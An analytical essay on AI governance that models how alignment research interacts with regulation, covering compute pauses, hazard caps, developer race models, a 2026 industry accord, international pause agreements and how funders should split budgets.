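In the model, if the company instead uses the pause to move computing power from capability research to safety research, the chance of catastrophe falls to 15 percent. Safety research then has 11 times its usual share of computing power but produces knowledge only 2.16 times as fast, because Gan assumes that half of the usual learning needs no dedicated computing power and that the other half has diminishing returns.

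If researchers learn nothing during the pause, m is zero and only the downside w remains, so the pause adds exposure to the current model without making later ones safer.

Computing power also grows during a pause, so the company can afterwards move faster through the more dangerous levels of capability and spend less time at them. When Gan includes this effect, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if nobody learns anything. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises that chance, because the company's model is already dangerous by then. Gan assumes that rushing from one level to the next is no more dangerous than advancing slowly. If rushing is more dangerous, the catch-up after a pause could increase the risk.

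### How research changes the value of each rule

Gan also compared the rules at different levels of safety productivity, adjusting each one to delay AI by up to a year. The table shows how much each rule lowers the chance of catastrophe, in percentage points. A negative number means the rule raises it.

| Rule | A quarter of the fitted productivity | Fitted productivity | 1.5 times the fitted productivity |
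|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares for customers and safety | 15.3 | 58.6 | 68.1 |
| Pause, with capability research's computing power moved to safety | 20.8 | 54.8 | 65.5 |
| Pause, with all computing power for customers | 6.4 | 12.3 | 16.7 |
| Lag on the AI used for AI research | −12.1 | 6.8 | 20.3 |
| Cap on monthly hazard | −24.5 | 10.5 | 60.1 |

(The pause with more safety research saves slightly less here than the 60 points in the earlier example, because the company partly catches up afterwards.)

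All five rules are more valuable when research is more productive, so they look like complements to it. When research is weak, the lag and the cap do harm, because they keep the company at dangerous levels of capability for longer without making its models much safer. The result for the cap depends partly on how Gan's imaginary company complies with it, and the company's method may not be the best one.

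#### What stays fixed when research improves

The pattern also depends on the table's assumption that, without any rule, the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent however productive safety research is. To keep it there, Gan assumes the models are more dangerous when research is more productive. This is a sensible way to compare two people who agree on the 75 percent but disagree about how well safety research works.

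To estimate how a grant for alignment research would affect the case for a slowdown, a donor needs a different comparison, one that holds the danger of the models fixed and lets the risk without a slowdown fall as research improves. The grant doesn't make AI more dangerous, and it lowers the risk even without a slowdown, because companies still do some safety research at full speed.

Applying Gan's equations to a 12-month pause at the start, with the usual safety effort, shows how much this matters:

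| Safety productivity | Pause saves, if full-speed risk stays at 75% | Full-speed risk, if the models' danger stays fixed | Pause saves, if the models' danger stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the fitted value | 18 points | 94% | 13 points |
| Fitted value | 35 points | 75% | 35 points |
| Double the fitted value | 58 points | 32% | 26 points |

If full-speed risk stays at 75 percent, better research always makes the pause more valuable. If the models' danger stays fixed, the first doubling of productivity raises the pause's value, but the second lowers it because little risk is left for the pause to remove. So at the start of the takeoff, the donor's grant and the pause are complements when research is weak and substitutes when it is strong.

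The same choice can determine whether a rule seems to help. At half the fitted productivity, Gan's cap on hazard raises the chance of catastrophe by 6.6 percentage points if we hold full-speed risk at 75 percent. If we instead hold the models' danger fixed, the cap lowers the chance by 5.4 points, from about 94 to 88 percent.

### Limiting both the danger and the delay

A government may want to promise both that the hazard will never exceed some level and that its rules will delay AI by no more than a year. The second promise matters if another country could take the lead. Lifland and colleagues estimate that China would catch up in about a year if the United States halted development. Whether the government can keep both promises depends on how productive safety research is.

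Gan calculates the minimum productivity as follows:

1. The cap is a hazard of 0.049 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent per company.
2. Without any safety knowledge, running the final model would have a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the cap.
3. Reducing it that much takes ln 57, or about 4.05, units of safety knowledge.
4. If all computing power went to safety research at the fitted productivity, researchers would gain about 0.236 units a month and need 17.2 months.
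5. The takeoff can last 30 months at most, the usual 18 plus a year's delay.

If research productivity were less than 17.2/30, or about 57%, of the fitted value, 30 months would not be enough. No rule would then make it possible to keep both promises, whatever order the company did things in. The government would have to accept more danger or a longer delay, or find a way to make research more productive.

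This is a minimum, because a company that puts everything into safety research never builds the final model. Gan shows that a practical plan works if productivity is at least 0.69 times the fitted value. The company spends the first year entirely on safety research, then follows its original development schedule a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so capability research takes only an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can still go to safety research. At 0.69, the plan leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services. Gan's results don't show whether any plan would work between 0.57 and 0.69.

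Above the minimum research productivity, better research shortens the delay that the government needs. At the fitted productivity, the plan of this kind with the smallest loss to customers requires only 7.5 months of initial safety research, and customers lose 4.1 percent of five years' services. Better research can therefore make an inadequate one-year slowdown adequate, and further improvement can make part of that year unnecessary.

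Gan repeated the calculation with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed instead of 75 percent, and the minimum productivity was again 0.57. It didn't change because Gan also lowered the cap to match, from 0.049 to 0.010 a month, so researchers still had to reduce the hazard by the same proportion. If the government kept the original cap, the same formula would give a minimum of about 0.35. A 12-month pause that cut the cumulative hazard by the same proportion as before would lower the chance of catastrophe from 25 to about 10 percent.

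### Who gives up the computing power

A government can also increase safety research without slowing capability research, by giving it computing power that customers would otherwise use. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares taking computing power from customers with taking it from capability research. If it comes from customers, more capable models still arrive on time, but customers receive fewer services. If it comes from capability research, safety knowledge has more time to accumulate before each new level of capability. The company also spends longer at each level, and customers wait longer for better models.

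In the main example, customers can lose at most 11.5 percent of the services they would otherwise receive during the takeoff, equal to about 2.1 months of average service. Taking computing power only from customers, and giving safety research most of its extra share early on, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. If the starting chance is 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent. Early research is especially valuable because its findings protect more of the takeoff.

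The best rule Gan tested that also slows capability research does less than one percentage point better. But this comparison limits both rules to the same loss for customers, so it doesn't show that a slowdown would add less than a point to a program that customers already fund. A longer slowdown that imposed a larger loss on customers could reduce the risk much further.

Whether safety work should take computing power from customers or from capability research depends partly on what happens after the takeoff. If companies can then give customers most of the computing power that capability research was using, finishing late delays a large gain, so the safety work should use customers' share. Capability research is the better source if customers would receive less than about 63.5 percent of all computing power after the takeoff, or if capability research already uses more than about 64 percent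 during the takeoff. Gan notes that, in one leading company's accounts for 2026, at least 73 percent of spending on computing power is for uses other than serving paying customers.

Slowing capability research is also more attractive if researchers learn a lot without dedicated computing power, for example by observing models already in use. Extra time helps that kind of learning much more than extra computing power does.

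### When waiting has other costs

The toy model includes no harm from waiting, and Gan's risk estimates cover only the danger from AI. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) also counts the people who die before superintelligence could help them. About 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that Bostrom thinks superintelligence could cure.

Bostrom deliberately considers only people alive today. In his simplest model, they would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years if it succeeded, because medicine would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If the only choice were to build superintelligence now or never, building it would increase their average remaining life as long as the chance x that it killed everyone was below about 97 percent, since (1 − x) × 1,400 would then exceed 40.

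That argument favors building superintelligence over never building it, but people could also wait until it is safer. Bostrom finds that both very fast and very slow safety progress favor launching early. Fast progress soon makes AI safe enough, and slow progress makes waiting hardly worthwhile. The longest waits are best when progress is between these extremes, though nearer the slow end. Unless the initial risk is very high and progress is sluggish, the best wait is typically less than ten years. (If the risk is extremely high and research achieves almost nothing, the model recommends never launching.)

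The toy model reproduces the main pattern if we add the assumption that each month of delay does as much harm as 1 percent of the original hazard. Delay is then worth continuing until another month reduces the hazard by only that much, so the best delay is ln(100s)/s months when s is above 0.01.

| Safety productivity (s) | Best delay |
|---|---|
| 0.01 or less | none |
| 0.015 | 27 months |
| 0.027 | 37 months |
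| 0.086 | 25 months |
| 0.172 | 17 months |

When alignment research improves, an ideal planner would delay development longer if the research had been barely productive before, but would shorten the delay if it had already been productive.

The result also depends on whose interests count. Bostrom notes that his earlier work showed very long delays could be best for someone who also values all possible future generations, if the delays lower existential risk. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the danger of launching AGI against other threats that accumulate while humanity waits, and finds that accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity as a whole.

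### Early or late in the takeoff

Lifland and colleagues think that slowing down late in the takeoff is more valuable than slowing down early, because by then more capable AIs can help with alignment research and going too fast is more dangerous. They criticize fixed limits on computing power for capability research because most of the time these limits add comes at relatively low levels of capability. Bostrom similarly favors moving quickly to advanced AI and then pausing briefly before full deployment, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

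In Gan's main example, the best time to pause is at the start, because knowledge that researchers gain early protects every later model and pausing becomes more dangerous as models become more capable. With the usual safety effort, the value of a month's pause falls throughout the takeoff and becomes negative after month 15.9.

The two sides disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about research. Gan's example assumes that researchers learn equally quickly from weak and strong models and that everything they learn still works on later ones. If their productivity triples during the takeoff but all the knowledge lasts, the best time to pause is still the start. If productivity stays constant but half the knowledge becomes useless by the end, the best time is month 2.1, which is almost no better than the start. If both happen, the best time is month 9.2, when a 12-month pause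 lowers the chance of catastrophe by 47.9 percentage points, only about 3 more than the 44.8 from pausing at the start.

A cap on hazard can also rule out start dates for a pause that would otherwise be best. If both changes happen and the cap is 0.15 a month, a 12-month pause keeps the hazard below the cap only if it starts between months 13.5 and 15.8. Researchers don't learn enough during an earlier pause to protect the final models, and a later pause starts after the hazard has exceeded the cap.

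"Early" here means soon after AI has fully automated software engineering. Lifland and colleagues are confident that aggressive slowing should begin at roughly that point, and their median estimates for when that automation will happen range from 2027 to 2030. Amodei's comparison with bacteria concerns a much earlier period, when people could have learned little about dangerous models by studying existing ones.

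Lifland and colleagues disagree about whether to slow aggressively before the milestone. One reason to do so is that the government might change its mind while it waits, even if a month of slowing would be worth more later. Another is that more dangerous AI could arrive before people agree that the milestone has passed. Lifland and colleagues all support trying moderate limits immediately, partly so that officials and companies learn how to slow development before they need to do it in earnest.

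## How AI developers and governments respond to safety progress and to rules

The calculations so far mostly assume that alignment research affects only how well safety methods work. But better methods could also lead companies to take more risk, or governments to regulate less. They could make rules cheaper for companies to accept, or easier for legislators to write. Researchers have modeled the effect on companies in some detail, but there is much less evidence on governments.

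### Taking a safety gain as speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of precautions s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

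Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is. For each small unit of precautions that a team drops, it gains se/μ from being more likely to win and loses 1/n from being more likely to cause a disaster, where n is the number of teams. The two balance at

s = μ/(en),

or at full precautions if this exceeds 1. If μ and e are both 1, the risk of disaster is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five. Halving the enmity removes the risk with two teams and lowers it to 60 percent with five.

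Armstrong and his coauthors didn't include alignment research in their model, but we can add it. The result depends on the kind of progress alignment researchers make. The table shows results for two teams, with μ and e both set to 1.

| Progress in alignment research | Precautions each team takes | Chance of a safe outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 50% |
| Each precaution protects 1.5 times as well | 0.5 | 75% |
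| Every AI is 30 points safer, at no cost in speed | 0.2 | 50% |
| Every AI is 70 points safer, at no cost in speed | 0 | 70% |

AI teams keep their precautions when those precautions become more effective, because dropping one would then give up more safety. But if progress makes every AI safer regardless of what the teams do, they cut precautions until the risk returns to its original level. Further progress of this kind reduces the risk only once they have no precautions left to cut.

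Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, call this response "risk compensation". They distinguish it from moral hazard, which comes from shifting the harm onto someone else. In their model, two states learn more about a dangerous technology over time. In each period a state can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands well, or deploy the most capable version it can build. Making a given version safer directly lowers the risk, but it can lead a state to deploy a version it would otherwise have avoided, which can cancel part of the benefit or even increase the total risk. Past a certain level of safety, further improvements always help, and bitter rivals reach that level sooner.

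Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* uses a closely related model to argue that safety research helps most reliably when developers are so careless that they already build the most capable AI they can, because they cannot speed up any further. Moderately careful developers may offset a small improvement in safety by taking more risk, but the group considers it highly unlikely that safety progress would increase total risk.

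Risk compensation can also make research and a rule requiring precautions complements. In the third row of the table, research adds nothing because the teams cut their precautions from 0.5 to 0.2. If a rule held precautions at 0.5, the same research would raise the chance of a safe outcome from 50 to 80 percent. The rule would have changed nothing before the research, but after it the rule adds 30 percentage points. A rule that required only a 50 percent chance of safety would not complement the research, because the teams could still use the whole gain to move faster.

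### When cheaper computing power makes AI safer

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, ask how the price of computing power affects safety. In their model, each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. The odds that it avoids a disaster are

A · Xₛ^α · p^(−θ), where p = B · Xₚ^β.

Xₛ and Xₚ are the amounts spent on safety and performance, p is performance, α and β measure how strongly each responds to computing power, and A and B are constants. The important number is θ, a version of the alignment tax that measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises.

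If computing power becomes cheap enough for a developer to double both amounts, the odds of avoiding a disaster are multiplied by 2^(α − θβ). Cheaper computing power therefore makes AI safer when θ is below α/β and more dangerous when θ is above it. Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a developer starts with an 80 percent chance of avoiding a disaster. Doubling both amounts raises this chance to about 83 percent if θ is 0.5, but lowers it to about 74 percent if θ is 2. Jensen and her coauthors found the same dividing line for identical competing developers by solving the model numerically for many combinations of values.

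A tax on AI chips would therefore improve safety where θ is high and harm it where θ is low. Alignment research that lowers θ far enough could make a useful tax harmful, so the research and the tax are substitutes.

In this model, a small subsidy to one developer can also increase the risk of disaster, even if that developer is somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals. A large enough subsidy makes a disaster very unlikely, because the rivals can't keep up and the subsidized developer can afford to spend heavily on safety.

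Race models can disagree about whether sharing information about capabilities reduces risk, because their assumptions differ. Armstrong and his coauthors found that teams take more risk when they know more about capabilities. In their two-team example, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent if each team knows its own capability, or if everyone knows everyone's. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) used a different model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. According to Jensen and colleagues, they found that making capabilities public reduces the risk, except in very hostile races where cutting corners almost guarantees a win. A legislator considering a disclosure rule can't rely on either result without knowing which kind of race companies are in.

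### What people did in an experimental race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, observed how people behave in such a race. They recruited 338 participants online and paired them. In each round, each player chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and paid more immediately. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round. The player ahead at the end won 100 units of the game's currency.

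A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance was proportional to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. For a player who always chose Unsafe, it was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

In a comparison planned in advance, Fernández Domingos and Han found no significant difference in how often players chose Unsafe when they faced a maximum risk of 60 percent rather than 90 percent. If people respond to safer technology by taking more risk, players facing the lower maximum should have chosen Unsafe more often. Players' willingness to gamble in a separate task also didn't predict their choices.

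The prize may explain why the level of risk mattered so little. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe end up with 59 units each. If one of them chooses Unsafe just once, that player wins outright. The winner can then expect about 103 units when the maximum risk is 60 percent and 99 units when it is 90 percent.

Fernández Domingos and Han also found that in a level race, the odds that a player who had just chosen Safe would switch to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. Players who were behind also tended to choose Unsafe more often, but the evidence for this was statistically weaker. Because these analyses were exploratory, both results are better treated as ideas for the next experiment than as firm findings. Every participant faced the same kind of competition, so the experiment can't show how people would have behaved without a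 rival. It also left out harm to others, which is the main reason to regulate AI.

### A race that speeds up as safety improves

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds competition to the takeoff model from the previous section. Each of three companies decides how much of its computing power to use for capability research. A catastrophe at any of them ruins all three, but only one can win the commercial prize. A one-year head start over a rival multiplies a company's odds of beating that rival by 2.5.

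In Gan's main example, three companies race for a prize. A company that slows down risks losing the prize but counts only a third of the danger it avoids, because the other two companies bear the rest. It therefore accepts another month of delay only if this lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.083. If the companies instead chose a common speed to maximize their total profit, they would accept the delay for a reduction as small as 0.0025.

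Companies that are racing move at full speed, as in the earlier examples, with a takeoff of 18 months and a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If they all moved at a common speed, they would spend almost nothing on capability research, and takeoff would last 69 months.

Gan also calculates the effect of a rule requiring every company to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety research instead of 5 percent.

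| Chance of catastrophe | 5% on safety | 25% on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Companies race | 75.0% | 53.6% |
| Companies coordinate on speed | 5.8% | 4.1% |

The racing companies respond to the safety requirement by raising the share for capability research from 50 to 75 percent, the most they can. If they had stayed at 50 percent, Gan's equations would give a risk of about 46 percent. Speeding up therefore cancels roughly 8 of the 29 percentage points by which the requirement would otherwise have reduced risk. The companies also race faster when safety research becomes more productive, which cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the gain.

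The safety requirement removes 21.4 points of risk when companies race but only 1.7 points when they coordinate on speed, so the requirement and coordination are substitutes. But a 69-month takeoff is an extreme case. If the companies could delay by at most a year, the best common speed would still leave a 47 percent risk, so there would be much more risk left for a safety requirement to reduce.

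These figures depend on Gan's assumptions about the race. Gan set the strength of the competition so that companies would choose to use 50 percent of their computing power for capability research. The companies in the model also ignore revenue from customers during the takeoff. If they used 25 percent for safety and 75 percent for capability research, they would have no computing power left to serve customers. Real companies need that revenue, so they probably couldn't speed up as much.

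### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence together with the heads of the chip maker Nvidia and five AI developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. (An executive order from the same day replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).) Gan describes four commitments in the accord. Each company should:

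1. monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats
2. have an internal team make sure that these controls work
3. bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator
4. have an independent committee of its board oversee the results.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish the audits. It leaves legislation for later, with the statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

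The accord doesn't slow the race in Gan's model because it places no limit on speed. Each company still gains as much as before by getting ahead of the others. The audits could reduce the risk by leading companies to do more or better safety research, but the table above suggests that this has limits. Even if every company spent 25 percent of its computing power on safety, which the accord doesn't call for, the risk would still be 53.6 percent. Turning the four commitments into law would make them binding but still leave each company free to choose its speed. Gan's model can't show how well the audits would work.

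Trump also backed a rapid expansion of data centers that day, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). If the expansion makes computing power cheaper, the model by Jensen and her coauthors implies that safety could fall where the alignment tax is steep.

### When one company slows down

A company that worries about the race could slow down by itself. In Gan's example, if one of the three companies cuts its capability research to almost nothing, the others cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. This drop is about 27 percent of the reduction a common rule would achieve.

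This is much less than a common rule achieves, but roughly what we should expect from one company out of three. If the two rivals had ignored the slowdown, the risk would have been about 61 percent. In this example, their response lowers the risk slightly further, contrary to the common fear that they would race harder. With a smaller prize, however, rivals can respond to mild restraint by speeding up.

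Anthropic has since tried a much milder form of restraint. Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, on November 30, 2026, that the company had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continued. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks.

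Delaying one training run could have a larger effect if it persuades other companies or legislators to go further, or a smaller one if they conclude that companies can restrain themselves. An estimate of how long the delay holds up progress doesn't cover either possibility.

### Weak rules as obstacles or first steps

People who want strong rules also disagree about whether weak ones help. One objection is that a weak rule can directly reduce safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, the 2025 paper mentioned earlier, models a developer of general-purpose AI and the companies that adapt it for particular uses. In this model, a weak minimum standard can reduce safety if it applies only to those companies.

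Suppose that without a rule, the developer does four units of safety work and an adapting company does two. A new rule requires the adapting company to ensure a total of five. The developer can cut its work to one unit and leave the adapting company to do four, so the total falls from six to five. Stronger standards that apply to both companies can avoid this, and can even benefit both, because each can rely on the other to do its part.

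A weak rule can also change the chance of getting a strong one. The forum post *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?* suggests that a law requiring safety frameworks achieves little directly. If so, the law's political effect could easily matter more than its direct effect.

In the earlier example, a mild rule raised the chance that developers use good safety methods from 50 to 52 percent, and a strong rule raised it to 80 percent. If the methods work 40 percent of the time, the mild rule adds 0.8 points to the chance of a safe outcome and the strong one adds 12. Suppose the strong rule has a 30 percent chance of passing if the mild one doesn't pass first. The mild rule then does more harm than good if it lowers that chance below 25 percent. If it raises the chance to 35 percent, most of its benefit comes from making the strong rule more likely to pass. Better alignment methods would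 make both rules more valuable in the same proportion, so they wouldn't change these conclusions.

The record so far is consistent with mild measures either helping or hindering stronger laws. New York and Illinois passed laws similar to California's, and members of Congress then proposed the stronger SAFE AI Act, which suggests that mild laws can make stronger ones easier to pass. The accord's text also allows for later legislation. But on the day of the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. We can't tell from these events which laws would have passed without the earlier steps.

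### Whether good news weakens support for rules

No published study seems to have tested whether reassuring news about alignment changes support for regulating AI. The closest evidence comes from the climate experiments, in which reading about solar geoengineering barely changed average support for emissions cuts. But people might respond differently to news that researchers had made AI much safer, because most of those texts weren't reassuring in that way. We also can't infer much about legislators from these experiments.

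A government may be right to regulate less after real progress in alignment research, because that progress lowers the value of a rule that stops development. But it might cut regulation too much. We can calculate how large the cut would have to be to cancel the benefit of the research.

In the earlier formula z + (1 − z)su, z is the chance that a ban works, s is the chance that the leading AI is aligned, and u is the chance that an aligned AI can protect the world without a ban. Suppose z starts at 0.5 and research raises s from 0.4 to 0.7.

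| Chance that an aligned AI can protect the world (u) | How far the chance of a ban can fall before the research does net harm |
|---|---|
| 100% | from 50% to 0% |
| 50% | from 50% to 38% |
| 10% | from 50% to 48% |

If aligned AI could reliably protect the world, the research would be worth having even if it destroyed all hope of a ban. If aligned AI probably couldn't, the research would do more harm than good once it lowered the chance of a ban by about 2 percentage points. People like Barten, who doubt that aligned AI could protect the world, therefore have a reason to worry about reassuring news even when it is true. An experiment with a few thousand people could easily miss a 2-point drop. The worry matters less if a ban is very unlikely anyway, because a ban then has little support to lose.

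### Cheaper and clearer rules

Progress in alignment could instead make rules easier to pass. A company has less reason to fight a safety requirement if it can comply with little loss of speed or performance. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* treats the loss of usefulness as an important predictor of whether a safety measure is politically feasible, but says it might not be most of the explanation. A company may also oppose a rule it could easily meet because it dislikes giving the government power over its decisions.

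But making a safety method cheaper can lower the value of a rule that requires it, as in the earlier example of the alignment tax. So the rules that become easiest to pass may add the least. The exception is a rule requiring a method that most companies could afford but still neglect because of the race.

Research could also make rules easier to write. Legislators can require a model to meet a safety standard only if someone can test whether it does. If researchers could reliably measure whether a model is aligned, legislators could require models to be aligned, whereas California's law mainly requires companies to describe their methods. This argument seems plausible, but it doesn't show that better tests have led to stronger laws.

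The most detailed analysis of how safety research could help sustain a rule concerns an agreement between countries. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) considers a leading country and a rival six months behind it that agree to pause. Each could cheat by secretly continuing. At the start, a cheating rival would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader, which gives the leader time to discover the cheating and respond. But both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so by month 24 a secret program could catch up in 5.7 months.

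With less time to respond, the countries need more monitoring to deter cheating, and eventually the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to them. In Gan's main example, this happens when the rival could catch up in less than about 6.9 months.

| Terms of the agreement | The pause can last until |
|---|---|
| Both countries pause | month 18.9 |
| Both also do the same amount of safety research and verify it | month 25.5 |
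| Both pause, and monitoring costs half as much | month 31.8 |

Shared safety research prolongs the pause because it makes cooperation safer, a benefit that a country loses if it cheats. Both countries are then less tempted to cheat and are willing to pay for more monitoring. In this example, safety research and the pause are complements.

Progress that also made racing safer could have the opposite effect. The main example assumes values for what the countries gain and lose. When Gan instead uses risks from the takeoff model, with a 28 percent chance of catastrophe if the countries race, the agreement lasts only until month 0.1, because avoiding the race is worth too little to justify the monitoring. With an 80 percent chance, the agreement can't begin until month 6.1. Before then, resuming development would be so dangerous that the leader's threat to do so in response to cheating isn't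 believable. Safety research during the first six months makes the threat believable, and the agreement can then last until month 10.4.

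## Dividing limited money, people and political effort

Two policies can compete for the same money without being substitutes. A town can't spend the same dollar on both a flood siren and a road out of the valley, but each makes the other more useful. Policies can also be substitutes when they are paid for from different budgets. If the army builds a flood wall and homeowners pay to put their houses on stilts, the wall still makes the stilts less valuable.

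Campaigns for AI regulation may take money from alignment research, as some critics complain. But those critics still have to show whether a successful campaign would make the research more or less valuable.

### Which inputs alignment research and regulation share

| Input | Alignment research | Regulation of AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Donors' money | salaries and computing power | campaigns, policy research and drafting |
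| Technical people | most of the staff | some, to write standards and test models |
| Computing power | a lot | little, mainly for tests |
| Votes and legislators' time | little, unless researchers want public money | a lot |

Technical research and governance compete most clearly for donors' money. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* describes how one research organization will use the same funding to expand its technical team from 15 people to more than 30 and start a technical governance division. The two also compete for people who understand how developers train AI models, since such a person could work on alignment or help a regulator write tests.

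People may now be scarcer than money. Coefficient Giving is by far the largest funder of AI safety. Its head of AI grants writes in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that staff time is the main constraint on the work, and that the field has more promising projects than people to work on them. If so, more money for one policy could hurt another by drawing away its staff, even if the two are complements in effect.

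Political effort is mostly a separate resource, and money doesn't reliably buy it. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that political committees focused on AI spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections. The most expensive race was a New York primary. Public First, a network that wants stronger safeguards, spent about $15 million supporting Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's AI safety law. Leading the Future, which wants light regulation, spent more than $8.1 million opposing him. Bores lost to a candidate who had also campaigned on AI safety.

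Donors sometimes limit which political uses their money can go to. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First on the condition that none of it be spent on elections.

Opponents of a political campaign can also run campaigns in response, whereas few people spend money to undo alignment research. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61 percent more than a year earlier. Some AI companies favor more oversight, so not all of this lobbying opposes regulation. At that rate, the three companies spend about $30 million a year, which is small compared with the budgets of the largest safety funders, so a shortage of money is probably not the main obstacle to stronger rules.

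### Three ways to divide ten units

A funder dividing a fixed budget between two policies faces the same problem as an engineer deciding which parts of a machine to improve. The problem is hard because the value of improving one part depends on the state of the others. *Investment in Series and Parallel Systems to Maximize Expected Life* covers both machines that need every part to work and machines that need only one.

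**In the first case, both efforts must succeed.** As in the earlier model of rules that require safety methods, let the chance of a safe outcome be q × s. Each factor starts at 0.2 and rises by 0.05 for each unit spent on it. Splitting ten units evenly gives 0.45 × 0.45, or about 20 percent, while spending them all on one factor gives 0.7 × 0.2, or 14 percent.

In the second case, two barriers back each other up, so a disaster happens only if both fail. Each barrier's chance of failing is 0.8, minus 0.05 for each unit spent on it. Splitting ten units evenly leaves a risk of 0.55 × 0.55, or about 30 percent, while spending all ten on one barrier leaves 0.3 × 0.8, or 24 percent.

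**Case 3** uses the same barriers but adds diminishing returns. A barrier that receives x units now fails with a chance of 0.8/(1 + 0.2x). An even split leaves a 16 percent chance (0.4 × 0.4) that both barriers fail, and spending everything on one leaves about 21 percent.

The barriers are substitutes in both Case 2 and Case 3, yet the funder should choose one barrier in Case 2 and pay for both in Case 3. The risk is the product of the two failure chances, so removing a given share of one barrier's failures cuts the risk by the same share. In Case 2 each unit removes a larger share than the one before. The first lowers a barrier's failure chance from 80 to 75 percent, which removes one failure in 16, and the tenth lowers it from 35 to 30 percent, which removes one in seven. In Case 3 the first unit removes one failure in six and the tenth only one in 15, so the funder does better to begin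 funding the other barrier than to keep adding to the first.

Complements don't necessarily call for an even split either. Suppose there is a 0.7 chance that developers in Case 1 would use good safety methods even if the funder spent nothing. Research and the rule are still complements, but research is what's lacking, so the best plan is to put all ten units into it. That gives a 49 percent chance of a safe outcome, compared with 43 percent from an even split.

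The best split also depends on how much each unit of effort achieves. If both factors start at 0.2 but a unit of effort on the rule raises q by only 0.02, the best plan is to put two units into the rule and eight into research. An even split would do slightly worse than putting everything into research.

A common rule of thumb is to divide money so that the last unit spent on each policy reduces risk by the same amount. This works in Cases 1 and 3, but in Case 2 the even split satisfies the rule even though it is the worst possible split. A funder should therefore also check what would happen if all the money went to one policy.

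Political campaigns can resemble Case 2, because a bill that falls ten votes short usually changes little. Two half-funded campaigns may therefore achieve less than one fully funded campaign. A concentrated effort can also fail, as it did in the New York primary.

### How the best choice depends on other funders

Few funders control all ten units. *The one charity theorem* gives a short proof that someone with a small amount to give should almost always give it all to one charity. If the good that charities do depends smoothly on their budgets, the effect of a small gift is nearly proportional to its size, so the donor should give everything to the charity where the next dollar does the most good.

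The rule has limits. *Philanthropic diversification* points out that a very large gift, or any substantial gift to a very small charity, can have diminishing returns, so that another charity becomes the better choice before all the money is given. A comment on the blog of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, adds that large funders have another reason to split their money, which is that their programs may help each other.

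A small donor can mostly ignore how their own gifts interact with each other, but should consider how each gift interacts with what others have funded. The table shows what one more unit would add if others have already spent eight units on one of the two policies and nothing on the other.

| | Safety gained on the policy with eight units | Safety gained on the neglected policy |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1: both must succeed | 1.0 points | 3.0 points |
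| Case 2: backups with steady returns | 4.0 points | 2.0 points |
| Case 3: backups with diminishing returns | 1.8 points | 4.1 points |

If two policies are complements, the donor should usually fund the scarcer one. If they are substitutes, the donor should fund whichever would now lower the risk more for the same money, which may be the popular or the neglected one. A donor who splits the unit in Case 1 gains about 2.1 points, of which only 0.06 comes from the interaction between the two halves.

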